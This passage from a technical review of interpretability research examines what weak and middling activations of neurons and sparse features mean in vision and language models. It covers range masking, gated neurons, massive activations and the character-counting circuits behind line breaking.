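Larger studies have mostly kept to extreme images. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the original two-photograph task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. They found that more accurate models tended to have less interpretable units. Their scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human results across units, but the task used only the most and least activating images, so the scores don't measure how well anyone could predict activations in the middle of the range.

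Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, challenge the task itself. They replaced the most activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should have told participants almost nothing about what the unit detects. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could often use the least activating examples to rule out the wrong photograph. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to understand than the transformer, with earlier scores of 83% and 80% respectively, but the transformer scores higher relative to these baselines.

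This correction makes the original results less impressive, because some of the accuracy came from elimination rather than from the top images. It doesn't overturn the finding that accuracy falls for less extreme photographs, but it might explain part of the fall if elimination also works less well when the two photographs are more alike.

Colin and colleagues then tested sparse features from six vision transformers, including DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. Participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a standard classifier and 71 for DINOv2. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features. People can therefore feel they understand a feature from its top images without being able to reliably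 predict where it will respond, even when the feature was designed to be easier to interpret than a neuron.

One problem with top images is that they show more than what the unit responds to. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that sparse features in early layers often respond to only one or a few small patches of an image, so the whole image reveals little about the feature. Showing the most activating patches helps, but those patches still come from the top of the activation range.

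Some researchers now include weaker activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a language model captions of image patches together with the neuron's activation on each, scaled from 0 to 10. For one neuron, the list includes a blue and white sky at 6, a grassy field at 5 and a bird's feathers at 3. Gu and colleagues try two additions to the top images: images with low activations, and pairs of reconstructed images, one with the feature's activation lowered and one with it raised. The reconstructed pairs come closest to measuring a response curve, because they show the explainer how the image changes with the activation.

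## What do weak and middling activations mean in language models?

In vision models, weaker activations sometimes came from fainter versions of what the top images showed and sometimes from something unrelated. Both happen in language models too, with two further complications. Many recent language models have neurons that can reach the same activation in two different ways, and sparse features come from a separate network that makes its own errors.

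### Activation ranges for different topics

If a neuron responds to several concepts, each concept might have its own range of activation values. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in the language models BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers treated each label in a set of labelled texts as a concept. The texts included film reviews marked positive or negative, messages marked with an emotion, news stories on four topics and encyclopaedia articles in 14 categories. A "neuron" here is one of the numbers that a layer passes to the next. The researchers mostly used a layer near the end of the model, at the point in the text where the model gives its answer.

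For each neuron, they collected the activations on all texts with the same label. These usually formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with a different average for each label. The researchers' method, NeuronLens, assigns the label a range:

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on texts with that label, and τ sets the width. They chose τ = 2.5, which covers almost 99% of the texts with that label if the distribution is normal.

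They then tried to erase one concept at a time. They selected the 30% or 50% of neurons with the largest average activation on the concept, ignoring sign, and set an activation to zero only when it fell inside the concept's range. For comparison, they set the same neurons to zero on every text. Ideally, erasure greatly reduces the model's accuracy on texts with the target label and doesn't change it on other texts. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

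| Model and texts | Target, whole neurons | Target, ranges only | Other labels, whole neurons | Other labels, ranges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopaedia | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopaedia | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

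Masking only the ranges erased the target about as well as masking whole neurons and did less damage elsewhere. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. In the news experiment, Llama's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 7.0 to 8.0 with range masking and to 12.8 with whole-neuron masking. The method helped BERT less because neither kind of masking reduced its accuracy on the other labels.

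Even so, Llama lost about half to two thirds of its accuracy on labels that the researchers were trying to spare, because the ranges overlap too much. If two concepts have equally wide distributions and their averages are two standard deviations apart, a range that covers 99% of one concept's texts also covers 69% of the other's. The averages would have to be five standard deviations apart for the two ranges not to overlap. By Haider and colleagues' measure, the distributions in Llama overlapped by more than half in 56% of comparisons between news topics and 76% of comparisons between emotions. Separation was much better in BERT, where 86% of comparisons between encyclopaedia categories overlapped by less than a quarter.

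### Several meanings or one graded response

A neuron can have a different average activation for each label and still have only one meaning. Suppose a neuron measures only how technical a text is, and its average activation is 1 for sport, 2 for world news, 3 for business and 4 for science and technology. A researcher who sorted the activations by topic would find four bell-shaped distributions and would label the range around 3 "business", although that range is only part of a single scale.

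Separate meanings would look more like channel 136 in ResNet-50, which responds to snow at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. No obvious scale connects the two.

The texts that Haider and colleagues examined look more like points on a scale. For one neuron, they took science and technology stories from the bottom, middle and top of that topic's activation range. Stories at the bottom included ones about mice that could run marathons and soldiers voting by email. Those in the middle were about microprocessors, and those at the top were closer to business, covering subscription plans and stock exchanges. A second neuron had a similar gradient around business stories, with world news towards the bottom and technology towards the top. The researchers call these changes semantic transitions, a term that also fits a graded response. The evidence is only suggestive, because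 a language model identified the themes from ten texts at each point, and the researchers had told it which point the texts came from.

The shape of the distributions doesn't settle the question either. Haider and colleagues counted a distribution as practically normal if its cumulative curve stayed within 10 percentage points of the normal cumulative curve. A distribution with two equal humps four standard deviations apart would barely pass that test. Such humps are probably not typical, since they would make the tails much lighter than the researchers found on average, but individual neurons could have them.

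Successful erasure does not require separate meanings either. The researchers masked hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. On a business story, nearly all the selected neurons fall inside the business range and go to zero, while on a sports story some fall outside it and keep their values. Range masking therefore works as a rough topic detector that removes more activity when the target topic is present, and it would do so even if every neuron had one graded response. Part of its advantage may also come from setting fewer activations to zero. A useful control would mask an equally common range of activations unrelated to the target.

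A researcher could distinguish the two accounts directly by writing a series of texts that change gradually from one topic to another. If the neuron is graded, its activation should also change gradually across the series. If it has two separate meanings, a text halfway between the topics might activate it through either one, or not at all.

In both cases, lower activations are worth studying, because someone who read only the texts that activate the neuron most strongly would miss how weaker activations distinguish business from sport. But labeling separate ranges would be misleading for a graded neuron, because its response has no boundaries between them.

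### Neurons with two inputs

Many recent models use gated neurons, in which a moderate activation can be ambiguous in another way. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, the gate value g and the input value u, and multiplies them after passing the gate value through a smooth function:

activation = Swish(g) · u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + exp(−g))

Swish is close to g when g is large and positive, slightly negative when g is moderately negative, and close to zero when g is large and negative. A gated neuron's activation can therefore be positive when g and u are both positive or both negative, and these two cases can arise from very different texts.

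In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that shows the texts with the strongest activations for each of the four combinations of signs. They ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded the top 16 texts for each combination. They illustrate the tool with a neuron in the last layer that makes "again" more likely to be the next word when its activation is positive.

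| Gate value | Input value | Activation | Texts with the strongest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, up to 3.48 | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, down to −5.12 | The next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, up to 1.58 | "Again" is the next word, or a plausible one |

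The activations that make this neuron interpretable are therefore less than half as strong as its largest positive ones. They occur on only 17% of tokens, whereas a positive gate with a negative input occurs on 68%. A tool that listed only the highest and lowest activations would show the patternless examples and the adverbs but miss "again".

This follows partly from the formula. When the gate value g is negative, Swish(g) never goes below about −0.28, so an activation of 1.58 requires an input value with a magnitude of at least 5.7. Swish(g) has no such limit when g is positive. Activations with a negative gate will therefore usually be weaker than the rest, however clear their meaning.

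The example is strong evidence that ranking by activation can hide a neuron's most interpretable role, but it is one neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze chose it to demonstrate the tool. They still look at the extremes within each combination, so the tool does not show what a typical activation means. The distinction concerns only the causes of an activation, since two activations of 1.5 have the same direct effect on the next layer, whichever signs produced them.

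### Specificity and activation strength in sparse features

In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer language model and checked how specific its features were at different activation levels. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens that barely activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it above 5. Across all activation levels, the figure was 81%.

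The following year, the researchers who found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet did a similar test for concepts too abstract to recognise from the alphabet a text is written in. For each of four features, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Texts that strongly activated a feature matched its description well, and the ratings fell as activations weakened. The bridge feature responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions, and a feature for transport infrastructure responded weakly to instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. The researchers picked these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so an average feature may be less specific.

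Weak activations are also the most common. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the median text that activates the bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge, by the study's own ratings. The critique argues that the feature's name is therefore misleading.

The objection is correct about how often the feature is active, but weighting each activation by its strength gives a different result. If a feature's activations follow an exponential distribution, as the curve detector's did, the weaker half contributes only 15% of the total activation. Half of the texts that activate a feature could then be irrelevant to its label, while most of its total activation still came from relevant ones. Someone replying to the critique adds that removing weak activations also harms a model's predictions, though less than removing strong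 ones does. As with Top Impact in vision models, the strongest activations matter most individually but don't account for everything the unit does.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same pattern in other models. One feature activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons. Its weaker activations also come from stories about conflict, where it responds to "troops" and "attack". Another feature's weaker activations share little more than a word with its strongest ones. It responds weakly to "shuttle" in a text that is not about space, and to "enterprise" where it means an aircraft carrier instead of the Space Shuttle Enterprise.

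Haider and colleagues also applied their range masking to sparse features in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Masking only the activation range typical of a target category again erased that category about as well as masking whole features, and did less harm to other categories. They conclude that sparse features still mix related concepts. But as with neurons, a graded response to one concept could also produce this result.

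### Removing the difference between weak and strong

If weak activations are the least interpretable part of a sparse feature, one solution is to use features that don't have them. Quirke and colleagues tried this with the binary features described earlier, which are either off or on.

They worked mainly with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the same activations. At each token, the usual version keeps only the features with the highest activations, for example the top 32, and uses their strengths to make the prediction. The binary version also keeps the top 32 but then sets their positive activations to 1. A step from 0 to 1 has no slope that training can use, so the researchers substituted the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve during training.

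In an ordinary transcoder trained on the small language model SmolLM2-135M, the researchers divided one feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength. In the top seven groups, the feature responded to several kinds of token in documentation inside Python code. In the bottom three, it responded to a wide range of non-code text. For this feature, middling activations were about as coherent as strong ones, and only the weakest were less coherent.

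Quirke and colleagues measured interpretability by having a language model write an explanation of each feature from examples spread across the feature's activation range, then use the explanation to tell activating texts from random ones. In SmolLM2-135M, the binary features lost their advantage on this test when the researchers weighted each feature by how often it was active, because a group of them were active very often and made little sense. No feature in the ordinary transcoder was active on more than 10% of tokens, so it had no such group.

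Quirke and colleagues hypothesize that when a feature is binary, other features must carry the information that its weak activations would have carried. An ordinary feature can represent its main concept with strong activations and correct small errors in the prediction with weak ones. A binary feature can't make small corrections, so training creates other features to make them. These would be active on all sorts of texts, and no concept would describe them. The researchers therefore suggest that it may be impossible to completely eliminate units with mixed meanings.

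A comparison with binary numbers makes this plausible. Writing the numbers from 0 to 15 in binary takes four digits, each 0 or 1. If all 16 numbers are equally common, each digit is 1 as often as it is 0, and you can tell almost nothing about a number's size from its last digit. On/off features that jointly represent a continuous quantity could be active just as often and be just as hard to interpret individually.

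But the experiment doesn't isolate weak activations. Binarising a feature removes all differences in strength, including those between middling and strong activations, and makes any remaining weak activation as strong as the rest. So the frequent features could be replacing information from anywhere in the range. To check, one could test whether weak activations in the ordinary transcoder predict when the frequent binary features switch on.

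The result may also not hold for larger models. In SmolLM2-1.7B, which has over ten times as many parameters, the binary features scored higher even when the researchers weighted them by frequency, with 0.80 against 0.66 on one test and 0.70 against 0.67 on another (1 is a perfect score). This was a single training run, but it is evidence against the claim that the lost information always reappears as uninterpretable features.

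The scores can be too high. One binary feature with a perfect score was explained as responding to "search" and related words. When the researchers read the feature's texts, they found several places where such a word appeared but the feature was off. The random texts in the test rarely contained those words, so the error did not affect the score.

Uninterpretable activity can still affect a model's predictions. The researchers sorted the features of one binary transcoder into groups by interpretability score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and ablated one group at a time. Ablating almost any group raised the model's prediction error by about the same amount, except for two groups with very high scores, which raised it more. A researcher who ignored the features that are hard to explain would therefore miss much of what the transcoder contributes.

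### Evidence, interference or a faulty dictionary

"Scaling Monosemanticity", a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, gives several possible reasons why features are less specific at low activations. A weak activation might mean that the model has some evidence for the concept but is not confident, or that the text contains something related to it. It might also come from interference between features or a fault in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. The feature's description could also be slightly wrong.

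A feature's weak activations can have low specificity even if the feature measures evidence well. When a concept is rare, most tokens that show weak evidence for it are not instances of it, as in the earlier example of a concept that occurs in one token in 1,000. The Arabic feature fits this account. Three quarters of its weakest activations were on other text, but being barely active still raised the odds that a token was Arabic by a factor of about 260. An activation above 5 raised them by a factor of about 38,000.

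Some weak activations are also correct even though the researchers' test counted them as errors. In the same 2023 study, a feature for DNA sequences sometimes responded to text that did not match a simple rule based on the letters A, T, C and G. Nearly all of the examples where the feature and the rule differed were DNA containing a space or punctuation mark, or the characters that introduce a sequence. Ablating the feature on those introductory characters made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

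Middling activations are often real graded responses. Ablating the Arabic feature worsened predictions of Arabic text both at high activations and at about half that level, though the effect was larger at high activations. For the character-count features described earlier, a weak activation can just mean that the count is near the edge of the feature's range.

Whether the weakest activations mean anything is more doubtful. Anthropic's researchers found that setting activations below a threshold to zero made features more specific without greatly increasing the reconstruction error, so the dictionary can't depend much on the weakest activations. A second dictionary in the 2023 study, trained on a copy of the model that had itself been trained from a different random start, also contained an Arabic feature. This feature was more specific at activations between 0 and 1, which suggests that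 some of the first feature's weak responses were accidents of training. But the language model differed too, so the accidents could have come from training either the model or the dictionary.

Jermyn and Gurnee, in *Features & In-context learning*, raise the same suspicion about comparisons across languages. They found that a text and its translation shared more of their active features when the texts were longer. One explanation they consider is that spurious activations dominate the comparison, including small ones caused by model uncertainty or an imperfect dictionary.

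Interference is harder to confirm. It should make a feature weakly active whenever certain other features with similar directions are strongly active, whatever the text is about. Researchers could test for this directly, but a fall in specificity does not establish it. Interference too small to matter also seems unlikely to explain the Python feature, because the transcoder kept only the 32 highest activations at each token.

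All of these causes probably contribute, in proportions that change with activation strength. Middling activations are usually related in some way to the strong ones, and the faintest are the most likely to be errors. The boundary between middling and faint activations varies by feature, so no single cutoff, such as half the maximum, would suit every feature.

### When the largest activations mislead

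Very large activations can be misleading for a different reason. Language models often produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, at particular positions such as the first token. These values can be nearly the same whatever the text says, and models use them to direct attention that isn't needed elsewhere to certain tokens.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied how massive activations affect sparse features in ten language models. In the middle layers, these activations caused between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in activity to lie along one direction, the first principal component. A sparse autoencoder has to reproduce this component to get a good score, but it can do so in many ways.

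For example, suppose that the component has a value of 100 and the model has no activity along some second direction. A single feature that points along the component could reproduce this with an activation of 100. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) could also reproduce it, with activations of about 83 each. Their contributions along the component add up to 100, and their contributions along the second direction, +67 and −67, cancel. If a researcher ablates one of the two features, the other's contribution along the second direction no longer cancels, and the language model receives a large signal in a direction where it originally had no activity.

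The damage makes both features look important, although neither represents anything in the text. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero, then retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in the second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Removing only the part of a feature's contribution that lay outside the main component reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, as expected under the cancellation account.

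The choice of ablation matters here, as it did for ResNet-50. In GPT-2, only about 6% of the top 50 features recurred when the ranking used ablation to zero, but 83% recurred when the researchers instead replaced each activation with another nonzero value from the same feature. This replacement helped less in Pythia-1.4B, where 27.5% recurred.

Massive activations also distort the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, the share of variation it reproduces. If w is the main component's share of the variation and the dictionary reproduces that component almost exactly, then

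error outside the component ≈ total error / (1 − w)

where both errors are fractions of the variation concerned. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionary reproduced 99.96% of all variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the main component, which includes most of what distinguishes one text from another.

To correct both problems, Delisle and Tan removed the main component before training the autoencoder and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features then recurred, up from between 4% and 39.5%. The features also became easier to explain in most of these models. In Pythia-1.4B, the score for how well explanations of the top 100 features predicted where the features were active rose from 0.55 to 0.73, where chance is 0.5. If the autoencoder has already been trained, ranking its features without the 1% to 4% most aligned with the component works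 nearly as well.

This problem hardly affected the two Gemma-2 models, in which the main component was least dominant. It also hardly affected autoencoders whose training penalised the total strength of the activations, because two features that partly cancel need more total activation than one that points in the right direction. Anthropic used a penalty of this kind in 2023 and 2024, so the fall in specificity that its researchers found probably has other causes.

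A similar problem could affect rankings of neurons by average strength, such as the one Haider and colleagues used to choose neurons to mask. A neuron that stayed near the same large value on every text would rank highly for every concept without helping to tell them apart. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top-ranked neurons for positive film reviews were also top-ranked for negative ones. The researchers attribute this overlap to neurons with several meanings, but large values that hardly vary would also produce it.

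## Does a language model use slopes in its own computation?

Ablating a unit can show that its activations affect the output, but not that the model uses them to tell similar inputs apart. A better test is a task in which a small change in an ordered quantity reverses the model's decision. In one such task, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to break lines in text of fixed width, where one extra character can push a word onto the next line. Gurnee and colleagues traced much of this calculation from the first layer to the output.

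### Counting characters without seeing them

A language model receives text as a list of token numbers, which don't encode how long each token is. To break a line in the right place, it has to count the characters already on the line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, subtract the count from the width, and compare the result with the length of the next word. In the study's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring the line to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line.

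To test Haiku systematically, the researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

Most counts activate two of the ten count features described earlier, and neither activation alone determines the count. Suppose one feature's curve peaks at 45 characters and the next feature's at 55, and each curve is half a sine wave that falls to zero 10 characters from its peak. If the first feature is at 89% of its maximum, the count could be 42 or 48. The second feature distinguishes these counts because it is off at 42 and at 45% of its maximum at 48.

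The second feature is less active than the first but more sensitive to the character count. From 48 to 49 characters, its activation rises by 0.13, while the first feature's falls by 0.08. If both are equally noisy, the second feature supplies 79% of the information about a small change in the count, as in the earlier example of four units reading a circle.

The curves widen at higher counts, and Gurnee and colleagues point out a parallel in animals' perception of number. With the same noise, doubling a curve's width doubles the smallest difference it can resolve.

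Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar curves, which suggests that the curves are not an artifact of one dictionary. But some features also depend on the line width. Three features respond when the character count is between about 20 and 45: one at all widths, one mostly on long lines, and one mostly when the line is nearly full. A medium activation of the third feature could mean that the count is on the slope of its curve, or that the count is near its peak but the line is far from full.

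### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues also looked at the count without using features. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's activations after an early layer. Six directions captured 95% of the variation between these averages. Within those six dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve in order of count. The ten features reproduce this curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

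A straight-line fit to the activations explains 98.5% of the variation in the count, so it is surprising that the counts lie on a curve. A model could store the count along one direction, but 150 equally spaced counts would then require either very large activations at the top of the range or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours well apart while all its points stay at a similar distance from the origin. The bending also gives a unit's response a peak.

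Packing a long curve into few dimensions causes what the researchers call ringing. They trained 150 probes, simple classifiers that each recognise one count from the activations. A probe's response falls on either side of its own count, then rises slightly again further out. A weak response can therefore come from a count well beyond the flank, although the model's attention mechanism mostly suppresses these distant responses.

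When the researchers used the probes to estimate the count after the second layer had begun to sharpen it, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 5 characters. They attribute this error to noise in the model's representation. Here, variation caused by other differences between the texts acts as noise.

To check that the model uses this curve, Gurnee and colleagues first ablated the directions that contain it. Prediction error rose greatly when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. They then edited the count in the "aluminum" example with

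a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where a is the original activation, μ₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters, and μ_c is the average at some other count c. Making this replacement in only six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

### Attention heads that sense the end of the line

The model still has to compare the count with the line width. It does this with attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, then copies mostly from the earlier tokens whose vectors best match the current token's.

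Each line-break token carries information about the width of the line it ended. In the model's activations, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (1 means the same direction). Inside certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the similarity rises to almost 1, with each count matched to a slightly larger width. A boundary head therefore attends to the previous line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the line's width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer has almost no such alignment.

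Three boundary heads in one layer use different offsets, so their responses peak at different distances from the end of the line. The table shows where each head's output changes most.

| Characters remaining | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Changes most | | |
| 5 to 10 | Changes most | | Changes most |
| 10 to 15 | | Changes most | Changes most |
| 15 to 20 | Changes most | Changes most | |

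With head 0 alone, the model could not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, because the head's output is similar for both. The two distances probably lie on opposite flanks of its response curve, with a flat top between 10 and 15. The outputs of the other two heads change in exactly that range. Each head's output varies along a nearly straight line, but the sum of the three traces a curve in two dimensions, where each distance has its own position and the positions are evenly spaced. Ablating those two dimensions again mainly harmed line-break prediction, and replacing their values with the average for a different number of remaining characters changed the prediction in the "aluminum" example.

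Later layers compare the distance with the length of the next word. The two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, the boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived ranked a true line break above another token 91% of the time. Some features become active only when the next word is too long, and others only when it just fits.

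The heads that build the count are also staggered. At the start of a line, each head attends only to the last line break. After a number of tokens that differs between heads, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead, and its output shifts towards a higher count. One head makes this change after about four tokens. Each head behaves roughly like a unit with a rising response curve whose flank covers part of the line. Estimates from five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variation in the count, and those from 11 heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

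### How close this comes to flank coding

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location, and to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Their explanation of the boundary heads is closer to the slope argument. They say the model needs several heads because each has good resolution only where its output changes.

However, the interventions ablated or replaced the whole representation of a count, including the features at their peaks, rather than the flank activations alone. The experiments establish that the model uses the count and the distance to the end of the line, but its reliance on the flanks is an inference.

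The boundary heads give strong evidence that the model uses slopes. The sum of their three outputs can differ between 12 and 13 characters remaining only if at least one output differs. Head 0's output hardly changes there, so heads 1 and 2 must supply most of the difference. The same reasoning applies less securely to the count features, because they come from a dictionary that researchers trained, not from the model itself. The heads read the whole curve, and a dictionary that divided it at other points would put the features' peaks and flanks at different counts.

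The 5-character error is another reason for caution. It is nearly 80% of the flank width (the height divided by the steepest slope) of the half-sine curves in the example above, which is 6.4 characters. In the earlier simulations of four neurons, a neuron contributed most at its peak once the threshold exceeded a certain fraction of the flank width, which ranged from a sixth to a third. By that standard, the count features in the first layers may contribute more by indicating the model's rough position on the line than by separating adjacent counts. The comparison is crude because the error covers all counts, a few large misses could dominate it, and features at higher counts have wider flanks. The representation also becomes sharper over the next few layers.

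A direct test would change a feature's activation only when it is between, say, 20% and 80% of its maximum, then compare the effect on line breaks with that of an equally large change near the peak. But two neighbouring features normally rise and fall together in a fixed pattern. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that intervening on a single feature can push the activations off the curve, into a state that no input normally produces. Some of the effect on line breaks would then come from the abnormal state instead of the lost information. Shifting both features to their values for a neighbouring count would avoid this but would no longer isolate the flank of one feature.

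### Line breaking in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated much of the study on openly available models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line, measured how often each model predicted a line break where one belonged, and trained linear probes to read the count at each layer. For GPT-2, the accuracy is a range over four model sizes, and the other figures are for a single model.

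| Model | Line breaks predicted | Variation in count explained by probe | Best layer | Variation between averages in top three directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% | 5 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% | 6 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 74% | 3 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7% | 36% | 6 | 78.8% |

The main finding held up in the stronger models. Their average activations lie in order along a smooth curve, and different sparse features respond to different parts of the line. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, one feature's response peaks near 62 characters. The peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line. Model size doesn't explain the differences in accuracy, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the models' training data contained different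 amounts of wrapped text.

The results for the open models differ from those for Haiku in where the count is and how many dimensions it takes up. Haiku's count was easy to read after its first layers, but the best layer for reading it came after the first two in every open model. Three directions in the open models usually captured about as much of the variation as six did in Haiku.

Part of the disagreement may come from using only one line width. If every line is about 150 characters long, the count and the number of characters remaining always add up to about 150, so a probe's result could reflect either one. Haiku calculates the remaining characters later than the count, and represents them in fewer dimensions. But with line widths of up to 300 characters, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also found the count in three directions at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, so the models probably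 differ.

That study adds causal evidence from Llama, an open model. Llama's first predicted line break missed the correct position by 13.5 characters on average, and ablating the three directions sharply increased the error at every width tested. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* followed a small model as it learned to break lines at a fixed width. The curve appeared fairly suddenly, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Ablating the count directions had no effect early in training, but the effect grew as the curve formed.

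A model may predict line breaks poorly even when a probe can read the count from it. The probe read the count slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, but Pythia-160m predicted far fewer line breaks correctly.

### Why labels miss the counting

Automatic labels for the features in open models often sounded plausible but missed the features' role in counting characters. Sinii and Balagansky needed the response curves to identify that role. A feature that responds about 62 characters into a line can be active on almost any word, and a list of its top-activating examples does not show how far into the line each one occurs. A person or language model reading the list is likely to look for a shared topic instead.

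Gurnee and colleagues had the same trouble with Haiku. They found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but could not tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers systematically varied the line width and the character count. For example, one group of features represents how many characters were left unused when a line ended early. This helps predict the next word, because a word short enough to fit in that space would have been on the previous line. Someone who read only the texts that activate such a feature could mistake it for a plain line-break detector.

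The features were still essential to the discovery. Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to find the mechanism using only probes and interventions but made little progress, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for.

An accurate label can still omit the continuous scale that a feature belongs to. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by Goodfire, the company behind Bhalla and colleagues' study, describes one feature labelled as cold weather and another as extreme heat. They respond at opposite ends of a curve that represents temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. Both labels are accurate for their own part of the curve, but neither shows that the model represents temperature continuously.

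Bhalla and colleagues found that features usually cover such curves unevenly, with some dividing one stretch very finely and several others overlapping on another. The continuous quantity still affects the output. When the researchers moved a model's activations gradually from the average for one weekday to the average for the next, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly.

### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

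Bassi and Tomar looked for the same structure in four other tasks, using two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They studied how deeply brackets are nested, how far a line of Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and the order of magnitude of a number.

The feature curves were clearest for bracket depth. In the smaller Gemma model, 15 of the 20 most depth-sensitive features at one layer peaked at more than three times their average activation. They included a feature that responds only outside all brackets, one whose activation increases steadily with depth, and one that peaks at the greatest depth. For indentation and table rows, the features mostly responded to the first value, such as "not indented".

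The results for number size were much less orderly. More than half of the top 20 features at one layer were selective for some range of sizes, but their curves were erratic, and none rose or fell consistently with magnitude. This fits Bassi and Tomar's view that neat curves appear only for quantities a model can compute locally, though they call that view tentative because it rests on four tasks. Haiku's character count is a partial exception, because it depends on all the tokens since the last line break but still lies on a smooth curve.

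The evidence for fine distinctions between bracket depths is weaker than it looks from the feature curves. In the smaller Gemma model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction, and only depth 0 has a clearly different direction. Most of the variation along the curve could therefore reflect just whether there are any brackets. The probes identified the depth in at least 99% of the training examples but only 53% to 57% of new ones. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

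To check where the information lies, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's activity along three directions with the activity of a token that had a different value. For indentation in the smaller Gemma model, replacing activity along three random directions had no effect on the probe's accuracy, but replacing it along the chosen three reduced accuracy from 93% to 43%. This shows that a probe needs the chosen directions to read the indentation, but the researchers did not measure the model's output, so it is not established that the model needs them to write correctly indented code.

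### Whether separation predicts behaviour

If a language model compares quantities using the differences between their activations, it should make fewer errors when those activations are further apart. Cacioli (2026) tested this in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, using methods from the study of human perception. Weber's law says that the smallest difference people notice is a fixed fraction of the quantity, called the Weber fraction. Someone who can barely tell 10 from 12 has a Weber fraction of 0.2, and should barely be able to tell 100 from 120.

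Cacioli took 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000, placed each in five simple sentences, and averaged the model's activations over those sentences. Cacioli then asked whether the distance between two numbers' averages grows with the difference between the numbers or with the difference between their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, 100 and 200 are as far apart as 10 and 20.

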